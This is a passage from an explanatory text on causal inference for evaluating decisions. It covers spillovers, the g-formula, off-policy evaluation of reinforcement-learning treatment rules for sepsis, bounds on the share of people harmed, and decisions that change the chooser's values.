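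Averaging several outcomes can reduce the noise. Suppose a choice improves ten areas of life by 0.05 standard deviations each. Testing each area separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for ten chances of a false alarm, takes about 10,650 people per group. Testing the average of the ten measures takes about 2,300 per group if each pair has a correlation of 0.3. But gains and losses can cancel in an average, and somebody has to decide how much each area should count. Averaging also doesn't remove confounding, since a bias of 0.1 shared by all ten measures is still 0.1 in their average.

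### Effects on other people

Part of a choice's effect may fall on people who didn't make it. These spillovers are easy to miss in a record with one row per person. Suppose 100 office workers retrain as electricians and each gains £600 a month, while the extra competition costs each of the 1,500 electricians already in town £20 a month. The newcomers gain £60,000 a month in total and the others lose £30,000. An analyst who compares the newcomers with their former colleagues won't see those losses. Even an analyst who looked for them would need a very large sample. If electricians' pay has a standard deviation of £800, a £20 loss is 0.025 standard deviations, which takes about 25,000 people per group to detect. The analyst also couldn't use other electricians in the same town to estimate what pay would have been, because competition has affected all of them.

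Spillovers can also distort the comparison between treated and untreated people. Suppose 20% of a town would catch flu if nobody were vaccinated. Half the town is vaccinated by lottery, and 4% of the vaccinated and 12% of the unvaccinated catch flu. The gap between the groups is 8 points, but the town's overall rate is 8% instead of 20%, a drop of 12 points. The comparison understates the benefit to the town, even though the lottery was fair, because the vaccinations also protected people who didn't get them.

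Researchers can capture such effects by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, if the effects stay within town borders. This requires many more people, because neighbours tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra resident adds less information. With 100 people measured in each town and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' outcomes, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then require about 37,400 people in 374 towns per group.

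Ordinary decision records seldom have the links needed to look for spillovers. If a couple move for a job and their daughter has to change schools, her exam results appear in her own row, perhaps in a different register. Unless somebody has linked her row to her parents' rows, an analyst studying the move will not count her results.

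## Long sequences of decisions

People seldom make an important choice just once. Someone who moves abroad decides again each year whether to stay, and the answer depends on how the last year went. Doctors in intensive care may change a patient's treatment many times a day, depending on the response to the last dose. For each person, a record of such decisions lists circumstances and choices in turn, ending with the outcome. An analyst judging a whole course of treatment has to deal with confounding at every step, and earlier choices affect later confounders.

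### Treatment-confounder feedback

Suppose that 2,000 patients have a serious infection. On the first day, doctors toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets a drug. On the second day, they measure each patient's blood pressure and use their own judgement, giving the drug to 90% of patients with low pressure and 10% of patients with stable pressure. The table shows how many patients got the drug on both days or on neither, and how many in each group survived.

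| Day 1 | Blood pressure on day 2 | Patients | Same choice on day 2 | Survivors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Low | 250 | 225 | 135 (60%) |
| Drug | Stable | 750 | 75 | 60 (80%) |
| No drug | Low | 500 | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| No drug | Stable | 500 | 450 | 315 (70%) |

Blood pressure on day 2 confounds the second decision, because patients with low pressure are more likely to get the drug and more likely to die. It also depends on the first decision, because the first dose halved the share of patients with low pressure. When a treatment affects a circumstance that influences both the next treatment and the outcome, the pattern is called treatment-confounder feedback.

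Of the 300 patients treated on both days, 195 survived (65%), compared with 340 of the 500 patients who were never treated (68%). The drug appears to lower survival by 3 percentage points if blood pressure is ignored. But three quarters of the patients treated twice had low pressure on day 2, compared with a tenth of those never treated.

Adjusting for blood pressure in the usual way also gives a wrong answer. Among patients with low pressure, survival is 60% with the drug and 50% without it. Among patients with stable pressure, it is 80% with the drug and 70% without it. The estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, but this leaves out the benefit to patients whose pressure stayed stable because of the first dose. The true benefit of treating everyone on both days instead of neither is 15 points.

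Adjusting for blood pressure also causes collider bias if an unrecorded trait, such as frailty, affects both blood pressure and survival. A patient whose pressure is low despite the first dose is probably frailer than one whose pressure is low without it, so the first dose looks worse than it was.

### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, now known as the g-formula. For two periods, with L for the circumstance measured between the two choices, it is

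average outcome if everyone followed a₁, then a₂ = sum over each value l of P(L=l | A₁=a₁) × E[Y | A₁=a₁, L=l, A₂=a₂]

The formula averages the blood-pressure groups' survival rates, weighted by how common each group would be after the first choice. With the drug on both days, survival would be 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75%. With no drug on either day, it would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60%. The difference is the 15 points that both simpler methods missed. If patients also differ at the start, the analyst applies the formula within each set of starting circumstances X and averages the results.

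The proportions depend only on the first choice. The analyst who ignored blood pressure had in effect used the proportions among patients who got a second dose, which reflect the doctors' decisions. The g-formula remains correct when frailty affects both blood pressure and survival, as long as the doctors don't act on signs of frailty that the record omits. It can also evaluate flexible rules, such as giving the second dose only to patients with low blood pressure.

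The formula needs the following assumptions at every decision:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among people with the same recorded history so far, the choice is unrelated to the potential outcomes. The coin guarantees this on day 1. On day 2, it would fail if doctors also treated patients who looked pale, and pallor predicted death.
- **Overlap.** For every history that the plan could produce, some people must go on to make the plan's next choice. If doctors never gave a second dose to patients with stable pressure, the 80% in the table would be missing.
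- **Definite choices.** "Drug" has to mean the same thing each time, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome.

These conditions are harder to meet as histories get longer. With two choices and two possible blood-pressure readings at each of 20 steps, there are more than a trillion histories. No hospital's patients cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so analysts must use models that assume similar histories have similar results.

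### Reweighting recorded histories

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new rule for choosing would perform from data produced by people who followed other rules. A common method is importance weighting, which counts some recorded histories more heavily than others. The weight of a history is a product over all its decisions:

weight = product of (probability that the new rule makes the recorded choice ÷ probability that the doctors made it)

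In the example, to evaluate a rule that always gives the drug, anyone who missed a dose gets a weight of zero. Each of the 225 patients with low pressure who were treated twice gets a weight of (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.2, and each of the 75 with stable pressure who were treated twice gets (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.1) = 20. The two groups then represent 500 and 1,500 patients, and their weighted survival rate is 75%, the same as the g-formula gave.

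Since 75 patients now represent 1,500, chance has more influence on the result. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measure this with the effective sample size. This is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example the effective sample size is about 129, so the record of 2,000 patients gives roughly as much information about this rule as 129 patients who had followed it.

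The usable data shrink quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a new rule agrees with recorded practice 80% of the time, independently at each step. The share of histories that match the rule at every step is 33% after five steps, 11% after ten and about 1% (0.8²⁰) after twenty. Of 10,000 patients with 20-step histories, only about 115 would match throughout. If 6% of patients die, those 115 would include about seven deaths.

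Importance weighting requires the probability of each recorded choice, but not a model of how patients' conditions develop. Nobody knows these probabilities for human doctors, so analysts estimate them from the same record. If the doctors acted on something unrecorded, the weights will be wrong.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become the standard test case for these methods. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient responds. Either treatment can do harm. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that as many as two thirds of patients develop fluid overload, and that high doses of vasopressors are associated with higher mortality.

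In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. It used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for a rule that earns the most reward over a sequence of actions. Such algorithms often learn by trial and error, but this one learned only from hospital records. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and allowed 25 treatments, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. They estimated that the learned rule would do better than the doctors, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the rule's recommendations.

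The second finding is weak evidence, because the doctors and the algorithm may have agreed more often about patients who were easier to treat. The first finding depends on the assumptions behind off-policy evaluation, which Liu and colleagues gave reason to doubt. They trained a similar system on 21,189 intensive-care stays and found that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment. The algorithm treats patients in the same "state" as interchangeable, so if a state mixes mild and severe cases, confounding by indication makes withholding treatment look safer than it is.

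To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues defined 200 states using the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcomes. Patients with and without septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, who were in the same state then received more similar vasopressor doses, which suggests that the states captured more of what the doctors had acted on. But the results were still odd. The system rated 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence. Its estimates also showed no significant difference in value between the doctors' practice and a rule of giving no vasopressors and almost no fluid.

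Taken at face value, that would mean the doctors' use of these treatments achieved nothing on average. Remaining confounding seems a more likely explanation, and the 99% confidence doesn't rule it out.

The recommendations also depended on the choice of reward. At first, the system earned a reward only when a patient left hospital alive and a penalty when one died. The researchers then added a surrogate reward for any fall in the patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour step. The share of doctors' decisions that the system rejected fell to 64.0%, and its average fluid recommendation fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per step.

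### When effects appear before causes

Another problem arises before any learning begins. Nurses and doctors record measurements and treatments at irregular times, so researchers usually group them into equal time windows, a step called binning. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) describes a common mistake in this step. As Emory University explains, researchers summarise the patient's condition over a window, then treat the summary as the basis for the care given in that same window. But the summary isn't complete until the window ends, and the doctor may have started treatment hours earlier.

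Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 60 at 8:00 and 9:00, a doctor then starts a vasopressor, and the readings at 10:00 and 11:00 are 80. The average for the window is 70. The doctor treated a patient with a pressure of 60, but the algorithm uses 70 as the pressure at which the patient received the drug. That starting value already includes part of the drug's effect, so the algorithm can't attribute that part to the drug. An analyst makes a similar error by adjusting for second-day blood pressure when judging the first day's dose.

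Tang and colleagues found this flaw in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including one of Tang's own earlier papers. In their simulations based on clinical data, a rule learned from misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. A rule learned without the flaw reduced mortality by 8–10%, but the simulations don't establish that it would save real patients. Testing a rule on other records with the same misalignment doesn't reveal the problem, because the misalignment inflates the rule's estimated performance there too.

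The proposed fix is to pair the summary of one time window with the treatment given in the next. This keeps the treatment's effects out of the starting condition, but it can also leave out the reason for the treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving insulin. When a high glucose reading led staff to increase the dose, they did so after a median of 14 minutes.

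With four-hour windows, a high reading at 1:00 and a larger dose at 1:14 usually fall in the same window. The repaired record then pairs the dose with the morning's glucose and treats the high reading as a result of the dose. Frost and colleagues found that binning reversed cause and effect in this way for more than 70% of the pairs they studied, and that wider windows made this reversal more common. Averaging also hid dangerous highs and lows within windows that looked normal.

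### Choosing the length of a step

Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps, following the AI Clinician. Critics had objected that a patient's condition can change much faster than that. Shorter steps lose less of this change, but they divide the same stay into more decisions, which makes off-policy evaluation less reliable.

Sun and Tang tested time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, using the corrected alignment. Each history covered up to 80 hours, or 80 one-hour steps or 20 four-hour steps. They estimated how likely doctors were to choose each treatment from how similar patients were treated. They also mixed each learned rule with a little of the doctors' practice so that fewer histories would have negligible weight. They set aside about 2,750 stays for the final test. The table shows rules trained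 and tested with the same step length.

| Step length | Effective sample size | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% |

Sun and Tang conclude that rules learned with steps of one or two hours were the most stable and performed best overall, at least with this way of modelling the doctors. The pattern was different with a model based on a neural network. The doctors' survival rate was 94.09%, which lies inside all four intervals in the table, so none of these estimates shows that a learned rule would improve on their practice. At that rate, an effective sample of 48 patients would include only about three deaths.

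The effective sample sizes partly reflect how Sun and Tang chose the rules, since they set a lower minimum for the shorter steps. They needed a minimum because the estimated survival of candidate rules approached 100% when the effective sample was very small. A rule can look nearly perfect if the few heavily weighted histories all happen to belong to survivors, so picking the rule with the highest estimate would favour rules with the least evidence.

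Frost and colleagues propose keeping the actual times of decisions instead of using time windows. They tested this with 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. An artificial clinician adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and three algorithms learned from its records.

The algorithms that look for better actions did best with the original timings and outperformed the artificial clinician. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the clinician it had learned from. Evaluating the rules on the binned records hid this failure, because the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the rules achieved in the simulator. The predictions were fairly accurate with the original timings.

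The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so binning may be more or less harmful in hospitals than in the simulation. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 43 used records that researchers had converted to evenly spaced times by binning or a similar method, and only three tested their systems in a prospective human trial.

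### Timing vasopressin

A larger study applied these methods to a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add another drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals to find out when doctors should add vasopressin. According to a summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), the researchers trained the model on 3,608 of these patients and validated it on the rest.

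The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. Lesnick reports in a review for JournalFeed that the model also recommended starting it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when the norepinephrine dose was lower. When doctors' decisions matched the model's recommendations, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, a reduction of that size would lower that to about 35%.

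But this is the same kind of comparison as the AI Clinician's, and unrecorded differences between patients could explain some or all of the gap despite the adjustment. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials make it risky to read the 19% as an effect of following the model. They don't refute the model, because the drug could help when doctors time it well for each patient even if it showed no clear average benefit under the trials' rules. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at such decisions.

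The reward is another point of dispute. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, reports that the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Before any discounting for time, 20 reductions would cancel out one death. The guide warns that small rewards can add up over many steps and influence the rule too much.

A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving some doctors the model's advice and leaving others to decide as usual. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding its use nationally.

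### What a released record must preserve

Hospitals and companies often simplify their records before sharing them, to protect privacy or make the files easier to use. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which details outside analysts need to evaluate a new rule. They assume that the original record has no unmeasured confounding and satisfies overlap, and that the analyst knows how the original decision-makers chose. Their theorem covers only a single decision, because sequences also require information about how people's circumstances change between steps.

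The theorem uses the weights from off-policy evaluation. A release may merge different histories into one category, but an answer is guaranteed only if all the merged histories have the same weight for each choice. For example, in the second-day decision about the infection drug, doctors treated 90% of patients with low blood pressure and 10% of those with stable pressure. Evaluating a rule that treats everyone requires a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 for treated patients with low pressure and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for treated patients with stable pressure. If the release leaves out blood pressure, the analyst can't tell which weight each patient needs, even with data on more patients.

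If the doctors had instead treated half of each group, every treated patient would have a weight of 2, and the release could safely omit blood pressure. But if the analyst wanted to evaluate a rule that treats only patients with low pressure, treated patients would have a weight of 2 if their pressure was low and 0 if it was high, so the analyst would need the readings. The details a release must keep therefore depend on how people made the original decisions and which rules the analyst wants to evaluate. Comparing two rules can need less detail than estimating how well either one performs, because the analyst can ignore any group that both rules treat identically.

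The benefit of keeping more data depends on which details are kept. Lee and colleagues tested different ways of adding detail to a simplified dataset of video recommendations, splitting each original category into up to 64. Categories based on the rules under evaluation typically shrank the range of possible answers to comparisons between rules by 93%, compared with 26–30% for categories based on users' general characteristics or chosen at random.

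Lee and colleagues also examined HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages people to be active. A later version of the app used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. They took 6,590 moments from the original study, removed the recorded 40-minute totals and grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into longer windows. With five-minute windows, typically 6.6% of cases could not be assigned to one side of the threshold. With 30-minute windows, 48.9% could not. Restoring one number, the 40-minute total, resolved every case.

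## Whether a particular choice was good for a particular person

Randomised trials and off-policy evaluation both estimate averages, but someone looking back on a move or an operation usually wants to know whether it left them better off than the alternative would have. An action with no average effect may have affected nobody, or it may have helped half of the people who took it and harmed the other half.

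### How many people an action harms

Suppose a perfect experiment with millions of participants finds that 60% of people do well with an action and 50% do well without it. Some people would do well either way. Call their share g. The action helps those who do well only with it, and harms those who do well only without it, so

share helped = 60 − g, and share harmed = 50 − g

The share of people who do well with or without the action can't be above 50%, because only 50% do well without it. It can't be below 10%, because 60% do well with the action, and 60% and 50% add up to 110%, so the two groups must overlap by at least 10 points. The share harmed, meaning those who do well only without the action, is therefore between 0 and 40%.

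| Kind of person | If harm is as low as possible | If harm is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Does well only with the action | 10% | 50% |
| Does well only without the action | 0% | 40% |
| Does badly either way | 40% | 0% |

Both columns produce exactly the results of the experiment, so more participants would not help to choose between them. If p₁ is the share who do well with the action and p₀ the share who do well without it, the general rule is

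larger of 0 and p₀ − p₁ ≤ share harmed ≤ smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2000) gives the matching limits for the share helped, here 10% to 50%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the limits for the share harmed and proves that data can determine this share exactly only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded circumstances has the same outcome under one of the options. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends the tightest possible limits to any number of options and outcomes.

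The limits are just as wide for someone who already knows how their choice turned out. Of every 60 participants who were given the action and did well, between 10 and 50 (17% to 83%) did well because of it. Of those who did badly with it, anywhere from none to all would have done well without it.

Recorded circumstances can narrow the range for the share of people harmed. Suppose half the participants are young, and 90% of them do well with the action and 40% without it. Among the older half, the figures are 30% and 60%. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%, but the action harms 0–10% of the young and 30–60% of the old, or 15–35% of everyone.

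Kallus found something similar in an experiment on job counselling in France. Switching unemployed people from private to public counselling appeared to raise employment slightly on average. But once he took their characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share harmed was above zero, even allowing for sampling error. Some people must have been worse off with public counselling, though we can't tell from the data which ones.

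### What people's own choices add

A trial leaves out useful information about what its participants would have chosen. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results are the same for men and women. Based on the trial alone, the share of patients harmed by the drug could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. A survey then records what happens to patients who decide for themselves whether to take it.

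| Of every 100 patients | Choose the drug | Of these, survive | Avoid the drug | Of these, survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 | 49 | 30 | 21 |
| Women | 70 | 19 | 30 | 21 |

Based on the trial, 49 men would survive if all 100 took the drug. Of the men who chose it, 49 already survived, so all 30 who avoided it would have died on it, including the 21 who survived without it. The drug would therefore have harmed those 21. If no man took it, 21 would survive, and 21 of the men who avoided it already did. The 49 who survived on the drug would therefore have died without it, so it saved them.

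For women, the same steps give a different answer. If all 100 took the drug, 49 would survive. Of these, 19 are choosers, so the other 30 must include every avoider. None of the choosers would have survived without the drug. It therefore saves 28 women in 100 and kills none.

Confounding is usually a nuisance, but it is useful here because the men seem to know something about how the drug would affect them, and comparing the trial with the survey reveals it.

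Tian and Pearl apply this reasoning to one person, an invented Mr A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. A court must decide whether the drug killed him. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, as did 14 of every 1,000 not given it. In a survey, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Those 28 deaths are 14 per 1,000 of everyone surveyed, which matches the trial's death rate without the drug. People who avoided the drug therefore account for all the deaths expected if nobody took it, so Mr A, who chose it, would have lived without it. If he had instead been assigned the drug in the trial, the trial results would have shown only that the probability that it killed him was at least 12.5%.

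The numbers in these examples were picked so that the limits would meet. With other numbers, the range may narrow without reaching a single value. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) keeps the same trial but changes the survey, and the share harmed could then be anything from 0 to 12%.

The method also assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population, and that the drug works equally well whether people choose it or researchers assign it. Dawid and Senn consider the first assumption very implausible. They point to an arthritis study made up of two trials with nearly identical designs, in which patients on the same drug had different results from one trial to the other. Trial participants usually differ from ordinary patients more than the patients in those two trials differed from each other.

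### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but a man should worry about a 21% chance that it will kill him. Dawid and Senn reply that a man who knows nothing else about himself has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so he should take it. Suppose his doctor counts a death caused by the drug three times as heavily as a life it saves. Since 3 × 21 = 63 is more than 49, the doctor withholds the drug, and 28 more men in every 100 die. According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), policies that weigh counterfactuals in this way will usually lead to more deaths.

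In defence of their approach, Mueller and Pearl describe another drug, which relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. It might affect nobody's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. They think patients with mild pain would take the drug in the first case and refuse it in the second. But in both cases, a patient who can't tell which group he belongs to has a 10% chance of dying whether or not he takes it. Refusing it in the second case makes sense only if he minds being killed by a drug more than dying of the disease.

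The two sides agree more about what to do next. Mueller and Pearl would use the finding about men to justify looking for a marker that identifies the 21% whom the drug would kill. If doctors found one, 70% of men could survive. Dawid and Senn point out that in this example the patient's own preference is such a marker. Men who want the drug have a 70% chance of surviving with it and none without it, and the figures are reversed for men who don't want it. Doctors could therefore ask each man what he wants and choose his treatment using expected outcomes alone. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, likewise argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases.

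Dawid and Senn seem to be right about future decisions, at least for someone who cares only about surviving. Their approach doesn't answer a widow's question of whether the drug killed her husband. They doubt that her question has an answer, since an answer would require that his fate without the drug was already fixed.

### Counting harm separately

Some researchers want AI systems to avoid harm as well as seek good results. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparison with a default, such as giving no treatment. For each person, it is the amount by which they would have been better off under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

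- Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. In total, 80% survive.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

Suppose that two treatments each raise survival from 50% to 80%. Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have lived without it, so it harms 10%. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the usual score, which would make an AI prefer Treatment 1. They assume that the AI knows the causal model. If it had only the survival rates from a trial, it could conclude only that each treatment harms between 0 and 20% of patients.

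In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) object to any rule that weighs harms more heavily than equal benefits. A player must fire a gun loaded with one bullet and can switch from a six-chamber gun to a seven-chamber one. Switching is obviously wise. But if the two spins are independent, then out of every 42 players, switching saves 6 who would have died and kills 5 who would have lived. If each death caused by switching counts double, the total is 6 − 10 = −4, so a player following the rule would keep the more dangerous gun.

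They trace the trouble to treating the result of a spin as a fixed fact about the player. They propose giving each player a probability of survival under each option and comparing those probabilities, which favours switching. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails for a different genetic group. Switching antidotes would harm particular people who were safe before, so reluctance to switch is easier to defend.

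Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight on harm. They prove that such preferences are consistent if people rank whole sets of potential outcomes instead of only the outcome that occurs. They also apply the numbers from the roulette example to a bail hearing, where cash bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of 12%. A judge might reasonably decide that this small net gain doesn't justify harming people through coercion.

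This answers the objection about incoherence, but the measurement problem remains. Koch and colleagues explain that data can determine the expected value of a decision only when its utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. An extra penalty for harm doesn't have this form because it depends on both outcomes together. The figures for roulette and bail were calculated by assuming that the two outcomes were independent.

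### Replaying one person's history

Computers can produce very specific answers to counterfactual questions. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) describes a method that takes a recorded sequence of decisions and searches for a slightly different one that would have turned out better for the same person. The paper tests the method on records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

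The algorithm uses a Gumbel-max model, which gives every possible next state a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the state with the highest score occurs. Once a patient's next state is known, the algorithm works out which random numbers could have produced it. It then changes the treatment, keeps those random numbers and calculates what would have happened.

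Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that many models can fit the same observed frequencies and still give different counterfactuals. They choose this type partly because it is "stable", meaning that a patient's result changes only if the new treatment makes some other result relatively more likely than before. In the opening example, the action raises the chance of doing well from 50% to 60%. Under a stable model, everyone who did well without the action would also have done well with it, so it harms nobody. The experiment's results are consistent with harm to anywhere from 0 to 40% of people, and the figure of 0 comes from the model's assumption. The overall results can't show that this figure is wrong, but results broken down by age could, as in the earlier example, where they implied that the action harmed at least 15% of people. Even a breakdown usually leaves a range, though, and choosing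 one figure from it requires an assumption about pairs of outcomes that nobody sees together.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision more highly when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died, even though they had all the information the physician had.

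The studies also included gambles for money. Students rated a gambler's reasoning more highly when the option he had turned down came out badly. Those who were asked about it said that outcomes should not affect such judgements, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

The operation was a sensible choice. If patients who survive it live to 70 on average, it offers an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it, as well as relief from pain. A death during surgery doesn't change that calculation. But the operation was bad for the man who died, because he would probably have lived about ten more years without it. The quality of the decision depends on what the physician could have known, while its effect on the patient depends on both of his potential outcomes. In a record of 100 such operations, about eight would end in death and look like mistakes, although all 100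 were chosen for the same reasons.

Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the odds are uncertain. Suppose a surgeon's death rate is equally likely to be 8% or 30%. After one death, the probability that the rate is 30% rises from one half to 30 ÷ 38, or 79%, and it becomes more reasonable to question the choice of surgeon. This reasoning does not justify the students' judgments, because they knew the odds.

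### Which outcome counts

Even if someone could see both potential outcomes, they would still have to decide what to measure. Records usually contain a proxy that is easier to record than the outcome people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which developers trained models to predict the cost of care instead of medical need, rearrest instead of reoffending, and supervisors' reviews instead of job performance. It cites research showing that a poor choice of proxy led to racial disparities in access to health care.

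Unlike a surrogate, which stands in for a later outcome, a proxy can be wrong even if researchers measure it at the right time. It can also change in response to a choice when the real outcome doesn't. If a man on probation moves to a district with more police, he is more likely to be rearrested even if he behaves as he did before, so a record of rearrests would make the move look harmful.

Income, health, happiness and regret are all plausible measures of how a choice turned out, and a choice can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a nurse leaves night shifts for a day job. She earns £300 a month less and sleeps better, but she misses her colleagues and is no happier. Whether the change was good for her depends on how much each of these matters, which a record can't show. Levitt's results at two months show a similar difference between happiness and people's sense of having decided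 correctly.

Regret is especially awkward because it depends on what people believe about the path they didn't take. Ben, one of the invented movers, may feel no regret about his 7 because he doesn't know that he would have scored 8 at home. Other people give up money to avoid regret. Koch and colleagues discuss a well-known experiment in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. But most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Assigning a value to each sum of money can't explain both choices, but adding a penalty for regret can. Taking the certain $3,000 may not be a mistake for someone who would have been miserable after gambling and losing, even though it looks like a small one when judged by winnings alone.

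### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes a person's values change between making a choice and living with it. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who hesitates to have children because his friends became boring when they did. He eventually has a child and becomes just as boring, but he is happy, and he approves of a life that would have dismayed him before. Ullmann-Margalit argues that neither his earlier values nor his later ones can settle such a decision.

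The table below gives invented scores for a woman who is deciding whether to have a child.

| Life | Judged by the values she has now | Judged by the values she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Without a child | 8 | 4 |
| With a child | 5 | 9 |

A survey would ask her to rate her life by the values she held at the time. It would record 9 if she became a parent and 8 if she didn't, so parenthood would appear to add one point. But parenthood takes away three points by her present values and adds five by a parent's values. Missing counterfactuals don't cause this disagreement, because all four ratings are known here.

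L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one, so the woman can't work out her scores before choosing by imagining the result. Paul suggests that the woman could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

One reply is that people can learn how such choices usually turn out by asking others who have made them. The woman needs to know how good parenthood would be for her, but may not need to know what it feels like. However, most parents chose to have children, so they may have been people whom parenthood suited. They also judge parenthood by the values they acquired as parents.

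Being glad about a choice afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice was good for the person. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, considers a teenager who has a baby and comes to love the child. She is reasonably glad she had the baby, but it could still have been better for her to wait. Her gladness comes from an attachment that the choice created, and she might have been equally glad about a child born ten years later.

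Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that decision theory can deal with changing values. A person can assign probabilities to the values she might come to hold, then divide the weight between her present and future selves. In the table, equal weights give 6 for life without a child and 7 for life with one. If she gives more than 62.5% of the weight to her present values, remaining childless scores higher. The method makes the disagreement between her present and future selves precise, but she still has to choose the weights, and she might choose different ones after having a child.

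## What can be inferred without random assignment

Without an experiment, how precisely an analyst can estimate an effect depends on how much they assume. Methods with strong assumptions give a single number, while those that assume almost nothing give a wide range.

### Adjusting for recorded circumstances

If the record of 1,000 workers had included a column for savings and family support, the analyst could have compared quitters with stayers separately at each level of support. The difference in satisfaction is −10 percentage points at both levels, so the average is −10 too. In general,

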